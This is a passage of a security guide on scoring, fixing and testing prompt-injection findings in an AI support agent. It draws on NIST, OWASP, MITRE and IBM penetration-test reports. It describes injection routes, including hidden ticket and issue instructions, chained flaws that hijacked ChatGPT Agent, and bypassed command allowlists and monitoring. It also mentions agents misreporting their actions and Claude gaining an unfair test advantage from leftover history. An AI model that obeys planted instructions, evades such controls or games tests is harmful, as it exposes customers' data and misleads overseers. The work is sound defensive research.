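One is whether the attack depends on special conditions, since it works only 30% of the time. Sysdig illustrates this metric with Dirty COW, a Linux flaw that an attacker can exploit only by winning a race between two operations, which makes success unpredictable. By analogy, a scorer could say that the support agent's randomness is such a condition. But the stranger can simply send more tickets. If attempts are independent and the true rate is 30%, which 60 trials establish only roughly, the chance of at least one success in ten tickets is

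$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^{10} \approx 0.97$$

A low success rate offers little protection when attempts are cheap and nobody is watching for them.

The other choice is how to rate the loss of confidentiality. "High" is a better rating than "low" because, although each success exposes only one person's address and orders, the attacker can choose the person and repeat the attack for every customer whose email address they know. With high confidentiality impact and no special conditions, the base score is 8.7.

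AI-specific schemes add questions about the system around the flaw. OWASP's AIVSS, a scoring system for agents, starts from the CVSS 4.0 base score and raises it according to what the agent can do. In version 0.8, the formula is

$$\text{AIVSS} = \left(B + (10 - B) \times \frac{F}{10} \times T\right) \times M$$

*B* is the base score. *F* is the sum of ten factors, each of which the scorer rates 0, 0.5 or 1. *T* is 1 if attackers are already using the attack, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. *M* is 1 if protections are weak or absent, 0.83 if partial and 0.67 if strong.

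The support agent acts without approval, has powerful tools, takes natural language as instructions and behaves unpredictably, so it gets 1 for each of those factors. It gets 0.5 each for its limited use of context, its partial logs and its memory of a ticket's earlier messages. It gets 0 for the other three factors because it has a fixed identity, works alone and can't modify itself. *F* is therefore 5.5. With *T* at 0.97 and *M* at 1, the result is 8.7 + 1.3 × 0.55 × 0.97, or about 9.4.

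| Change to one judgement | CVSS 4.0 base score | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 (high) | 9.4 (critical) |
| Randomness counts as a special condition | 8.2 (high) | 9.2 (critical) |
| Confidentiality impact is low | 6.9 (medium) | 8.6 (high) |
| All ten agent factors are at their maximum | 8.7 (high) | 10.0 (critical) |
| Existing protection is partial | 8.7 (high) | 7.8 (high) |
| Existing protection is strong | 8.7 (high) | 6.3 (medium) |

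The confidentiality rating affects the CVSS score most. The AIVSS score depends most on the rating of existing protection, which the scorer chooses from three numbers. The ten agent factors take most of the work but can add only 1.3 points here. The same evidence can also be used to raise or lower the score. The 42 failed trials show that the agent is unpredictable, which raises it, but someone could also present them as partial protection, which would lower it to 7.8. The company should reject that reading because nothing forces the model to refuse, and an attacker can retry.

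OWASP describes the lowest value of *M* as provisional and warns users not to average scores or to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as different priorities. Another limitation is that a company that scores its findings this way might rate almost all of them as urgent. In OWASP's ten worked examples, the CVSS scores run from 2.1 to 9.4 and fall into all four severity levels, but after the adjustment seven are critical and three are high.

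The breakdown is more useful than the total. In one example, an attacker gradually shifts the goals of an online assistant, and the score rises from 2.1 to 7.1. OWASP concludes that the agent's freedom and memory are the main danger in such cases, so the company should restrict those before it patches the underlying flaw. *SkillVetBench* (2026) provides some evidence that CVSS misses this kind of problem. Agent add-ons that exposed data averaged only 1.84 on CVSS 4.0, although a language model acting as judge labelled them suspicious. The judge may have been wrong. The support agent's leak scores much higher because the testers showed the whole route to the data.

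Other schemes add more adjustments. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) multiplies likelihood by impact, adjusts the result for context, regulation, exposure and remaining risk, and then runs simulations to show how uncertain it is. Each extra term may capture something real, but it also gives scorers another chance to disagree. A company should record the reason for every choice and keep to one scheme, so that it can at least compare its own findings.

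### Scoring by fixed rules

One way to reduce disagreement is to use rules to calculate the score from evidence. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) defines 62 controls and specifies which file or record assessors should inspect for each. The assessor rates each control from 0 to 3. A program then calculates how feasible each attack technique is, using the list of techniques and defences in ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The strength of a defence is the rating of its weakest mandatory control or its strongest alternative control, whichever is lower. If any essential defence has a strength of 0, the technique gets the highest feasibility level.

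The same evidence and rules always give the same answer, and an auditor can trace it back to a file. The researchers also used a solver to verify four properties of the rules, including that a stronger control can never make an attack look easier. They split the four properties into 302 checks, and the solver found no exceptions. The system owner still has to supply the impact, and the result is not a probability of attack.

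The rules are still a matter of judgement. Suppose the support company treats the record check and the recipient limit as mandatory parts of one essential defence. It builds the record check properly, which rates 3, but leaves recipients unrestricted, which rates 0. The defence then has a strength of 0 and the attack stays at the highest feasibility level, even though a ticket can no longer expose another customer's record. If the company had listed the two controls as alternatives, the strength would be 3. Fixed rules make such a decision visible and consistent, but they can't show that it was correct. They also don't use the 18 successes in 60 trials, so a company needs the test results as well.

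### Scoring the request and the response separately

When the danger lies in what a model tells or makes for its user, the severity of a finding depends on the request as well as the response. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how graders at the data company Scale AI rate both. They rate how harmful the request is before reading the response, because the more dangerous the response, the more malicious the request looks. They then rate how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm. A working vulnerability scanner is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code and a critical one if the user had named a victim. The graders score whole conversations, since an attacker can split a harmful job into harmless-looking pieces.

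This practice suits the support agent if graders rate its actions separately from its words. Emailing a record is correct when a customer has asked for their own data, but a serious failure when a stranger has asked for someone else's. A grader who sees only a well-written email containing an order history could pass both. Separate ratings also reveal when the agent refuses a legitimate request, which Oathout and colleagues count as a failure. A support agent that never disclosed anything would be secure but of no use to customers asking for their own data.

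### When small findings combine

Scores usually describe one flaw at a time, but attackers can use several together. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites and a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unknown software vulnerabilities. CAISI at first thought attackers could not use them because of the product's other protections.

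The team then combined them with agent hijacking, NIST's term for indirect prompt injection against an agent. The combined attack got past the protections about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where they had logged in. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

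The details come from OpenAI, which had an interest in presenting the work as a success. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms the collaboration and refers readers to the company's post. Neither source gives the number of attempts behind the 50%. Even so, the case shows how a ranking can go wrong, because a reasonable assessor looking at the two software flaws alone would have put them near the bottom of the list. CAISI's team included specialists in both cybersecurity and AI agents. If separate teams had tested the software and the model, each might have reported a minor problem.

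TechRadar's *Researchers claim ChatGPT has a whole host of worrying security flaws* also covers a group of ChatGPT flaws. The security company Tenable considered each one small, but together they formed a complete route to data theft. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* describes a familiar kind of web flaw that lets an attacker trick a logged-in person's browser into sending a request. Here, the request could create an autonomous agent under the attacker's control, so researchers at Zenity Labs rated the flaw critical.

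Feng and colleagues point out that a high score needs only one plausible route to harm, whereas a low score implies that no worse route exists, which a report rarely establishes. An assessor who gives a low score should therefore say what limits the danger. If that is another control, the score is only as reliable as that control.

Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, since 40 findings make 780 pairs. A team can narrow the search by recording what each weakness requires and what it gives the attacker, then looking for places where one weakness supplies what another needs:

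| Weakness in the support agent | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| The model obeys text in tickets | The ticket form | Influence over the model's tool requests |
| The record tool returns any record | Influence over the tool requests | Another customer's record in the model's input |
| The email tool accepts any address | Influence over the tool requests, and a record to send | The record in the attacker's mailbox |

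On its own, the model's tendency to follow instructions might produce only strange replies, and no outsider can use either tool directly. An assessor who reported these three weaknesses separately could reasonably rate each one minor, but together they produce the leak that scored 8.7. The company should give the whole route one rank and apply that rank to every weakness on it until a fix blocks the route.

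*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) takes a more formal approach. It draws a tree of the paths to each attacker goal, such as steering a medical system's recommendations, and scores each path as a whole. On the prompt injection path, for example, the attacker must gain access to the prompt channel and then inject instructions. The scores are rough because they come from known flaws that resemble each step but occur in other products. Even so, drawing the tree can reveal connections that are hard to see in a list of findings.

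Ranks also need to change when the system does. If the company gives the agent a tool for issuing refunds, the model's tendency to follow instructions in tickets could immediately start to cost money. The finding would need a new score, even though the model was no more likely to follow those instructions than before.

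## Choosing controls that answer a finding

After ranking a finding, a company has to decide what to change. A catalogue of security controls is a good place to start, because it lists protections the team might not think of and gives each one a name that suppliers and auditors recognise. But a control that suits a type of attack in general can still leave open the route the testers used, so the team has to check each candidate against the attack steps described in the finding.

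### Catalogues, baselines and overlays

NIST's main catalogue, SP 800-53, contains security and privacy controls for all kinds of information systems. Each control has a code that begins with the initials of its family. AC-03, for example, belongs to the access control family and requires a system to enforce the permissions its owner has approved. Some controls have enhancements, which add more specific requirements. SI-04 is system monitoring, and SI-04(02) adds automated tools that analyse events as they happen. Many controls also have blanks for each organisation to fill in. RA-05, for example, requires organisations to scan for vulnerabilities but lets them decide how often.

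Few organisations need the whole catalogue, so NIST also publishes three control baselines, which are standard starting sets for systems whose failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. Least privilege (AC-06), which means giving people and programs only the access they need, is in the moderate and high baselines but not the low one. Penetration testing (CA-08), in which testers try to break into a system, is only in the high baseline, so a company could implement the moderate baseline in full without doing any.

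An overlay adjusts this starting set to one kind of system. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, overlay writers can select controls from the catalogue, modify them, add guidance for a particular technology and set the values the catalogue leaves open. If the support company rates its agent as moderate impact, it begins with the moderate baseline, which covers general needs such as accounts, logs and backups. An overlay for agents could then include guidance that least privilege applies to an agent's tools as well as to employees. The company still has to decide how to apply that guidance to its own record tool.

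### One threat in the SAFE-AI matrix

*SAFE-AI*, the MITRE framework, links attacks to controls. Kressel and colleagues arrange threats in a matrix with a column for each of a system's four parts. Each cell lists the SP 800-53 controls that matter most there, and another column describes the residual risk.

The row for indirect prompt injection lists six controls, all in the platform column. The matrix gives only their codes, so the company has to interpret them:

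| Control | What it could mean for the support agent |
|---|---|
| AC-06, least privilege | The record tool can read only what the ticket requires |
| AU-06, audit record review | Someone regularly checks the logs for odd lookups and emails |
| CM-05, access restrictions for change | Only a few named people can edit the standing instructions and the application |
| SI-03, malicious code protection | The application scans attachments before opening them |
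| SI-04, system monitoring | An alarm goes off when the agent behaves unusually |
| SI-10, information input validation | The application checks each ticket before the model reads it |

Kressel and colleagues acknowledge that these controls have limits. An attacker can plant instructions in any data source the organisation doesn't control. Nobody can inspect a model's reasoning as they would ordinary software, so text that doesn't look malicious may still exploit an unknown flaw.

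All six controls are in NIST's moderate baseline. A company could have adopted all of them and still have the support agent's leak, for example because it took least privilege to mean that few employees should know the database password. For such a company, the row is most useful as a reminder to apply these controls to the agent itself.

The row also leaves out AC-03, access enforcement, which is the closest match to the missing ownership check. AC-03 appears in other rows, including the one for unauthorised access to data. The row for "excessive agency", meaning tools that can do more than the job requires, comes with advice to limit the tools, require human approval for all actions and check authorisation in the systems that the agent calls. A team that looked up only the name of the attack would miss AC-03 and this advice, so it should look up each cause in the finding separately.

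### NIST's overlays for AI

NIST is writing its own overlays for AI, with a method that starts from attacks. In an annotated outline from January, NIST (2026) describes three steps:

1. Map the attacks and mitigations in the agency's 2025 catalogue of attacks on machine learning to controls in SP 800-53.
2. Identify which of those controls an organisation should already have, on the assumption that it has implemented the moderate baseline.
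3. Tailor the controls to a particular use of AI.

The outline uses 11 controls as examples. Five are already in the moderate baseline and six would be additions, such as threat modelling by developers and measures to stop data leaving the system. NIST adds guidance to all 11 but doesn't rewrite any of their requirements. It fills in a blank in only one, RA-05.

Under the draft rule for RA-05, organisations scan a system when it goes into service, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals they set according to risk. The pipeline is the chain of software that prepares data and trains or runs the model. The accompanying guidance extends the scans to machine-learning libraries, which change often, and to model files.

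Tying scans to changes makes sense because new flaws could go undetected for months between yearly scans. But the rule works only if the organisation knows that something has changed, and the support company's provider might update the model without telling the company. Scheduled scans partly guard against this. Even a well-timed scan would probably miss the support agent's missing ownership check, since scanners mostly check for known flaws and wrong settings.

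The outline also covers a different kind of AI. Its examples are a system that predicts when machines will need maintenance and one that screens job applicants. The support company needs the planned volumes on generative AI and agents. The full series would be:

| Volume | Subject |
|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and method |
| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI |
| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI |
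| IR 8605C | Controls for AI developers |
| IR 8605D | Using single agents and groups of agents |

NIST planned to publish drafts of the first two by the end of June 2026 and to complete the series in 2027, but it appears to be behind schedule. The project's page, last updated on 20 October 2026, had only a concept paper from August 2025 and the January outline.

That update also renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order of 29 September that requires federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* notes that earlier documents keep their original wording, so anyone searching for the overlays should try both names.

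NIST (2026) is also revising the attack catalogue behind the overlays. The new draft, released under the same title on 9 November and open for comment until 18 December, has a separate index of attacks on agents, which could make it easier to map those attacks to controls. In the meantime, a company can use *SAFE-AI* or OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, which links 51 vulnerabilities in generative AI to controls in 25 frameworks. NIST describes its overlays as a voluntary starting point, and the same is true of any such mapping.

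### Two agents whose controls failed

A company can have the right type of control and still not stop the attack. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, May 2026) describes two tests that IBM Research carried out in 2025. Both systems were proprietary agents, which the paper doesn't name. The researchers thought proprietary agents might be safer than open-source ones because companies usually review their own products more strictly.

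#### The coding assistant

The first system helped programmers fix bugs on GitHub, a website where they store code and discuss problems with it. Anyone who could see a project could report a problem by opening an "issue". When the project's owner put a special tag on the issue, one or more agents read it, along with a copy of the code, and proposed a fix. A separate component chose the best proposal, either by majority vote or by asking a language model. If the owner had enabled editing, more agents wrote the code, and the system posted it for a developer to review.

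The testers considered two kinds of attacker. A contributor could open issues and read the code but not change it, much like the stranger who sends tickets to the support agent. An owner could also put hostile material in the code. Either might want to slip a vulnerability into someone else's project, steal private code or take over the computers that ran the assistant. The testers had the source code and worked on an isolated copy, but they thought a determined attacker could have learned much the same from outside, only more slowly.

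The assessors found that a contributor could mislead the assistant by inventing an error report. When the report contradicted the code, the assistant often believed the report and could be led to change its own copy of the code to match. This influenced the fix it recommended for the real project. Failed attempts also helped an attacker, because the assistant posted detailed comments in response. An attacker could practise on their own project before targeting a more valuable one.

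A contributor could also make the assistant run programs of their choice on its host machine. From that machine, the testers connected to a computer outside the company and reached cloud storage that held copies of other projects using the assistant. A bug report could therefore expose code from those other projects.

#### The agent-building platform

The second system let users of an AI service build their own chatbots from a library of tools. The attacker here was an ordinary user. Users could obviously build a malicious chatbot, so the testers left that out of scope and tried to reach things no chatbot should have access to.

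Two of the tools could run any Python code. In one, the testers asked for code that would give them remote control of the machine, and the model identified the code as possibly unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. The other tool had a debugging screen that ran the user's code without involving the model, so even a model that refused every unsafe request would not have prevented the attack.

The code ran in a container, which should isolate a program from the rest of the machine. This container allowed unrestricted connections to the internet and held security certificates and the addresses of internal services. It also kept files from earlier sessions, which could have exposed one user's data to another. The developers had imposed few restrictions because they saw the platform as a playground and expected users to add safeguards before putting a chatbot into service.

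#### Why the existing protections failed

When Eykholt and colleagues asked the developers which protections they had relied on, the GitHub team pointed to user approval. It considered owners who tagged an issue to be "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But an attacker could hide instructions in the formatting of an issue, so the owner saw a harmless report while the agent read the full text. Even an owner who saw everything could not have known which actions would follow, because they gave approval before the agent had chosen any.

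The team had also restricted the assistant to a list of permitted commands, based on those that agents often used in benchmark tests. Some permitted commands had little-known features that could start other programs. The software also checked commands by matching them against fixed patterns, so an attacker could attach a forbidden command to a permitted one. The list controlled which words the assistant could use, but the team had not worked out everything those words could make the computer do.

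Finally, the developers trusted the company's cloud monitoring, which had worked well enough for ordinary applications. The monitoring checked for suspicious activity from outside addresses, so it raised no alarm about the agent's actions, which came from a trusted internal service. Eykholt and colleagues compare such an agent to an insider whom an outsider can control. The logs also did not always record what the agent had read and decided, which would have made an attack harder to investigate.

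They recommend four kinds of control for every agent:

- **Sandboxing:** run the agent's code under an account with few rights, in an environment that contains no unnecessary tools or secrets and can connect only to approved addresses.
- **Fine-grained access control:** decide each tool request according to who the user is, who owns the data, how sensitive it is and what the task requires. A fixed role for the agent is too coarse, because outsiders can influence what the agent does with it.
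- **Input and output checks:** look for hidden or hostile instructions in what the agent reads, check its tool requests against fixed rules, and remove secrets from its output.
- **Logging and monitoring:** record what the agent read, decided and did, as well as its effects on the computer.

The evidence comes from only two systems and includes no success rates, so it can't establish how common these failures are. The paper also doesn't report a retest with the recommended controls in place. But the causes are clear, and each recommendation addresses at least one of them. The findings also qualify *SAFE-AI*'s advice to require human approval for all actions, since approval offers little protection if the person can't see what the agent sees.

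### Comparing kinds of control

Controls differ most in what has to go right for them to work:

| Control | Case for it | What it depends on | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a capability | Nobody can misuse a tool the agent doesn't have | No other tool can do the same thing, and nobody restores the first one | Staff have to do that part of the job |
| Isolation | It limits the damage even if an attacker controls everything the agent runs | The barrier has no gaps, such as an open connection or a leftover password | The agent can't use services outside the barrier |
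| Permissions enforced in code | They hold whatever the model has been persuaded to do | The program knows whose request it is handling, and the rules are right | Unusual but legitimate requests fail |
| Separating trusted from untrusted input | Hostile text never reaches the model that uses the tools | Only simple, checked values pass between the two sides | The agent loses details that don't fit those values |
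| Filters | They are quick to add and require no change to the model | The attack resembles something the filter recognises | Some genuine messages are blocked or delayed |
| Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them | One effort can protect every application that uses the model | New attacks resemble those in training | The model may refuse harmless requests |
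| Human approval | A person can notice problems that no rule covers | The person sees the real action and has time to think about it | Every approval takes time |
| Monitoring | It can reveal attacks that nobody foresaw | The logs cover the agent's actions, and someone responds quickly | Small for users, unless false alarms interrupt the service |

The first three controls don't require anyone to recognise an attack, which makes them a better basis for closing a finding than a filter or a better-trained model. The right one depends on the attack's route. Isolation would have helped most with the GitHub assistant, because the attack escaped from the place where the agent ran its code. It would do little for the support agent, which needs access to both customer records and email, and leaks data through normal use of them.

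The GitHub assistant's command list was also a rule enforced in code, but it failed because it checked commands by their wording. A general-purpose command line can do so many things that listing every dangerous combination is very hard. A tool that does one job, such as "fetch the order history for this ticket", is much easier to protect because the developers can control which record it returns. If an agent needs only three operations, giving it three narrow tools is safer than giving it a command line and trying to forbid everything else.

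Permissions can also become too complicated to manage. Eykholt and colleagues examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, as it stood in February 2026. It had lists of what to allow for the whole system, each agent, each session and each tool, with complex rules about which list took priority. Users could easily misunderstand these settings or loosen them to get something done. An automated audit might then find nothing wrong, because the settings were valid even though they didn't match what the user had intended. A few rules that staff understand may therefore protect a company better than a more detailed set they find confusing.

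Separating trusted from untrusted input is harder for a language model than for a database, but a developer can approximate it by dividing the work between two models. In the support agent, the first model could read the ticket without access to any tools and return an order number and a category from a fixed list, such as "late delivery". Ordinary code would check that the number contained only digits and that the category was on the list, then pass both to a second model that could use the tools. Hidden instructions in the ticket could still make the first model choose the wrong category, but they could not reach the second model. The customer's explanation wouldn't reach it either, so replies would be less helpful when a problem didn't fit the categories.

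A simpler version puts markers around the ticket and tells a single model to treat everything between them as information. This may help, but it still relies on the model to follow that instruction and ignore the attacker's, so it is closer to a filter than to real separation.

Attackers can get past both filters and adversarial training by changing their wording until something works. Both controls can still be worth having. A filter can be deployed within days, and it reduces the number of hostile tickets that the other controls must handle. Training is mostly up to the provider. The support company could add attack examples when it tunes the model, but it would need to check that the agent still helps people who write in unusual ways.

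Human approval works best for rare and serious actions. If the support agent sent 1,000 emails a day and a person spent 30 seconds checking each one, the checks would take more than eight hours, and that person would probably stop reading carefully long before the end. A reviewer could properly check a few exceptional cases a day. The reviewer should see the recipient, the data and the full text of the ticket, including anything the normal screen hides. A summary written by the model is not enough, because the attacker may have influenced that too.

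Monitoring is necessary even with strong controls, because developers make mistakes and attackers find new routes. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. But monitoring alone often detects a failure too late to prevent harm. Once the support agent has emailed a customer's address to a stranger, an alarm can only limit further leaks.

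### Controls for the support agent

Suppose the company first tries a filter that looks for instructions hidden in tickets, and the attack's success rate falls from 30% to 5% in the next test. The stranger can keep sending tickets, and would still have about a 40% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. The filter also doesn't change any of the later steps.

The better solution is to take two decisions away from the model: whose record to fetch and where to send the reply. The application has to make both. It can do this only if it knows who sent the ticket, so the developers have to solve that problem first. The resulting changes might be:

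| Change | Nearest control | Effect | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model reads a ticket, the application sends a one-time code to the email address given and waits for the sender to enter it. Customers who are logged in skip this | IA-08, identification of outside users | Strangers can't open a ticket in a customer's name | An extra step, which some people won't complete |
| The record tool no longer accepts a name from the model. The application supplies the confirmed customer's account number, and the database refuses to return any other record | AC-03, access enforcement | The model can't obtain another customer's record | The agent can't help someone with a relative's order |
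| The email tool no longer accepts a recipient. The application sends every reply to the confirmed address | AC-04, information flow enforcement | The model can't send data to anyone else | Customers who have lost access to their old address need help from staff |
| The record tool returns only the fields that support work requires | AC-06, least privilege | A mistake exposes less information | Staff have to answer questions about the other fields |
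| The application removes links to any site that isn't on a short list | SI-15, output filtering | The agent can't send customers to a fraudulent website | Someone has to keep the list up to date |

If the stranger repeats the original attack, the model may follow the hidden text as before. It calls the tool for a record, but it can't specify another customer. The tool returns the stranger's own record, or nothing if the stranger isn't a customer. Whatever the model then writes goes back to the stranger.

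Each of the two main changes also provides some protection if the other fails. If a programming error made the record tool return the wrong customer's data, the restriction on recipients would still prevent a stranger from redirecting someone else's reply. That restriction would not help if the wrong record went into the stranger's own reply, so the database should enforce the rule separately from the application.

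The rules will block some customers with legitimate requests. A man who asks about a parcel he sent to his mother can't see the details on her account, and someone who has changed email provider can't receive the code. The company can send such cases to trained staff. If there are many of them, the developers may feel pressure to let the agent override the rules, which would reopen the route the rules had closed. A separate process for each common exception would be safer. For example, customers could name another person who may ask about their orders.

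Until these changes are ready, the company could switch off the record tool and have staff look up orders themselves. This is slow, but it immediately stops the agent from looking up anyone's record, whereas the filter would only make the leak less frequent. If the company can't spare the staff, it could let the agent draft replies and have a person send them. This would be weaker, because a busy employee might not notice the wrong customer's address in a draft.

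The filter can stay after the permanent changes are in place if it doesn't hold up too many genuine tickets. If the company receives 2,000 tickets a day and the filter wrongly stops 1% of them, 20 people a day will wait for a reply. The company might prefer a filter that flags suspicious tickets for later review without stopping them. The logs should record each tool request, the account the application supplied and any link it removed. An alarm should go off if one address opens an unusual number of tickets, or if the database refuses a request, which should almost never happen if the code is correct.

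### The remaining risk

The model still follows instructions in tickets. A customer could get it to write something offensive or promise a refund the company doesn't owe, and then publish the reply. The new controls limit who receives an email but don't ensure that its contents are accurate.

The contractor from the threat model can do more harm by planting instructions in record fields, which the model reads when it answers a genuine customer. The model could no longer send that customer's record to the contractor, and the application would remove a fraudulent link. But the email might still include a request to ring the contractor's telephone number. To reduce this risk, the company could limit who edits free-text fields, log each edit and have the application block telephone numbers other than the company's own.

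An attacker who controls a customer's mailbox will receive the one-time code and can then see that customer's orders. A convincing impostor might also fool the people who handle exceptions. Either attack should harm only one customer at a time, which is much better than letting the agent read the whole table.

The model might also leak a name or address without using the record tool, by repeating it from the old tickets in its tuning data. Database permissions can't prevent this, because the information is now part of the model. The company could remove personal details from the tickets and have the provider tune a fresh copy of the model.

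The person responsible for the support service should then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because they can weigh it against the service's benefits and have the authority to shut the service down. The developers and testers should explain the risk but not accept it, because they may be under pressure to finish and don't control the budget for further repairs. The provider can't accept it on the company's behalf either. *SAFE-AI* also mentions transferring risk or managing it with insurance and contingency plans, but insurance would repay the company for only some of its losses. Most of the harm from a leak would fall on customers, who had no part in the decision, and the law may limit how much risk the company can accept for them.

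The decision should be in writing, with a separate entry for each risk. The entry for the contractor might read: "Staff with edit rights could cause the agent to send misleading text to customers. We accept this risk until 31 March, when the new limits on editing take effect. The head of customer support will reconsider this decision sooner if we give the agent a refund tool or receive a report of a fraudulent message." The date matters because a temporary exception can otherwise become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

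## Turning findings into tests of model behaviour

The support agent leaked data because nobody had built the ownership check specified in its design document, and no test detected that it was missing. The company has now built the check, but a developer who later rewrites the record tool could remove it without anyone noticing. A regression test guards against this by repeating the attack after each relevant change. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures.

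To turn a finding into a test, the team should:

1. Reproduce the failure in a safe copy of the system.
2. Fix the starting state, so that every trial begins in the same way.
3. Define the outcome that must not happen.
4. Choose a grader that can detect that outcome.
5. Add variants that exploit the same cause.
6. Add harmless cases that look like the attack.
7. Hold some cases back from the developers.
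8. Set the pass condition before running the test.

### Reproducing the failure and defining it

The team first runs the original ticket against the vulnerable version, release 4.2, until the agent leaks a record again. This shows that the test can detect the leak. Without that step, a pass on the repaired version might only mean that someone miscopied the ticket into the test program.

The starting state includes the customer records, the ticket history, the standing instructions, the model version and its settings. The test program restores all of them before each trial, because data left over from an earlier trial can change the result. Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage in some internal tests by reading the history of code changes from earlier trials. The support agent could find an earlier reply in a ticket and copy it. The model's answers will vary even from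 an identical start, so the team has to repeat each trial. The number of repetitions depends on what the team wants to show.

The obvious definition of the forbidden outcome is "the agent emails the other customer's record to the stranger", but this is too narrow. *AgentArmor* (2025) describes a benchmark attack that tries to forward all of a victim's unread emails. The benchmark counts the attack as a failure if one email is missing or the agent misspells the attacker's address. For the support company, half a record sent to a misspelled address is still a leak. It could forbid three events while the agent handles a customer's ticket:

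- The application returns another customer's record.
- An email goes to any address except the confirmed one.
- Another customer's details appear in anything that leaves the system.

Checking for the first event would have caught the 13 trials in which the model obtained the record but happened not to send it. To make the third event easy to detect, the team can give each invented customer details that occur nowhere else, such as a made-up street name. A search for that name will miss a translated or encoded copy, but the checks for the first two events don't depend on wording.

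### Choosing a grader

A short program can check all three events by reading the tool logs and the test mailbox. This is more reliable than asking a model to read the transcript and judge whether the attack worked, because the program checks facts, such as whether an email is in the mailbox, and gives the same answer every time. The transcript also includes the agent's own account of its actions, which may be wrong. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, which a test should verify by checking the database for a reservation.

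An injection that takes over an agent might also take over a model grading it. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore grades with code instead. Its agents work with simulated email, calendars, bank accounts and other services, on 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases, and a small function inspects what has changed after each trial. The accuracy of this method depends on how well the function defines the forbidden outcome, and *AgentArmor* criticises *AgentDojo*'s strict matching.

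*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that *AgentDojo* also gives the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary request, to check whether the agent can do it at all. If an agent can't forward an email when its own user asks, its failure to do so for an attacker isn't evidence that the agent is secure.

A model grader is necessary when the harm depends on what a reply means. The support agent could promise a refund in countless ways, so no list of phrases would catch them all, and people can't read thousands of replies after every change.

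Such graders can be badly wrong. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four of them with human labels on 596 model responses. A classifier built for the job found 97% of the harmful responses, but about one in six of the responses it flagged was harmless. Three small general-purpose models found 65%, 17% and 6% of the harmful responses. Gao used short, untuned instructions, and larger models may do better, but a company can't assume that its own grader does better.

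*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) also found, again with small models, that a reported success rate can depend more on the grader than on the attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that model graders become unreliable when the attacks or data differ from those used to validate them. It also warns about attacks that generate many candidates, since each candidate is another chance for the grader to wrongly report a success.

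If the company needs a model grader, it should ask the grader narrow questions, such as "Does this reply promise a refund?" Anthropic advises giving each question to a separate grader, allowing "unknown" as an answer and comparing the grades with those of human experts. The team can also show the grader the reply without the hostile ticket. This gives an attacker less opportunity to manipulate the grader, although the reply may repeat some of the attacker's text.

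### Variants and harmless look-alikes

The original ticket is one example of a wider failure, so the team should vary where the instructions appear, how the attacker disguises them and what the attacker asks for. The instructions might be in an attachment, in a delivery note on the customer's record, or split across two messages. The attacker might write in another language or ask for a fraudulent link instead of a record. Testing every combination is impractical, but the tests should include each place and each disguise at least once.

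The harmless cases check that the agent still does its job. A customer might write, "Please ignore my last message, the parcel has arrived." Another might paste in a suspicious email and ask whether it came from the company. Filters can easily mistake such tickets for attacks. *InjecGuard* (2024) found that well-known filters had learned to treat words like "ignore" as proof of an attack, and so introduced NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words common in attacks.

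Newer filters vary in how often they block harmless prompts. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Granite wrongly blocked 1.77% of the NotInject prompts with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three, while LLaDA-Guard blocked none. The support company should still write its own look-alikes, because its customers' harmless requests may look suspicious in different ways. Old tickets are a good source, once someone has replaced the personal details. *CAPTURE* (2025) takes a similar approach, placing trigger words in harmless requests that suit a particular application.

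### Held-back cases

Developers who can see every test case may accidentally build a defence that works only on those cases. The team should therefore hide some cases from developers and their coding tools. These shouldn't be chosen at random, because a random selection will closely resemble the cases developers can still see.

Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, measured how much this matters by training a small model to separate attacks from harmless prompts, using a synthetic dataset of 5,441 examples. The detector scored 100% on a random tenth of the training pool that had been held back, but about 70% of those prompts began with the same 50 characters as a prompt in the training set. When Akhi instead withheld entire kinds of attack, mainly encoded instructions and instructions split into pieces, accuracy fell to 75.5%. The detector still caught every attack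 hidden in a document, a kind it had trained on, but only 18% of the encoded attacks.

Adding just 24 examples of the withheld kinds to the training data raised the score on a related test from 66.7% to 96.5%. This is good news for anyone building a filter, but it also shows how quickly held-back cases stop being useful for testing how the system handles something new once developers have seen them.

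For example, the support company could hold back all attacks in attachments and tell developers only that "text in an attachment affected a tool request". If the developers need the full case to fix the problem, the team moves it into the ordinary suite and writes a new held-back case to replace it.

### The pass condition
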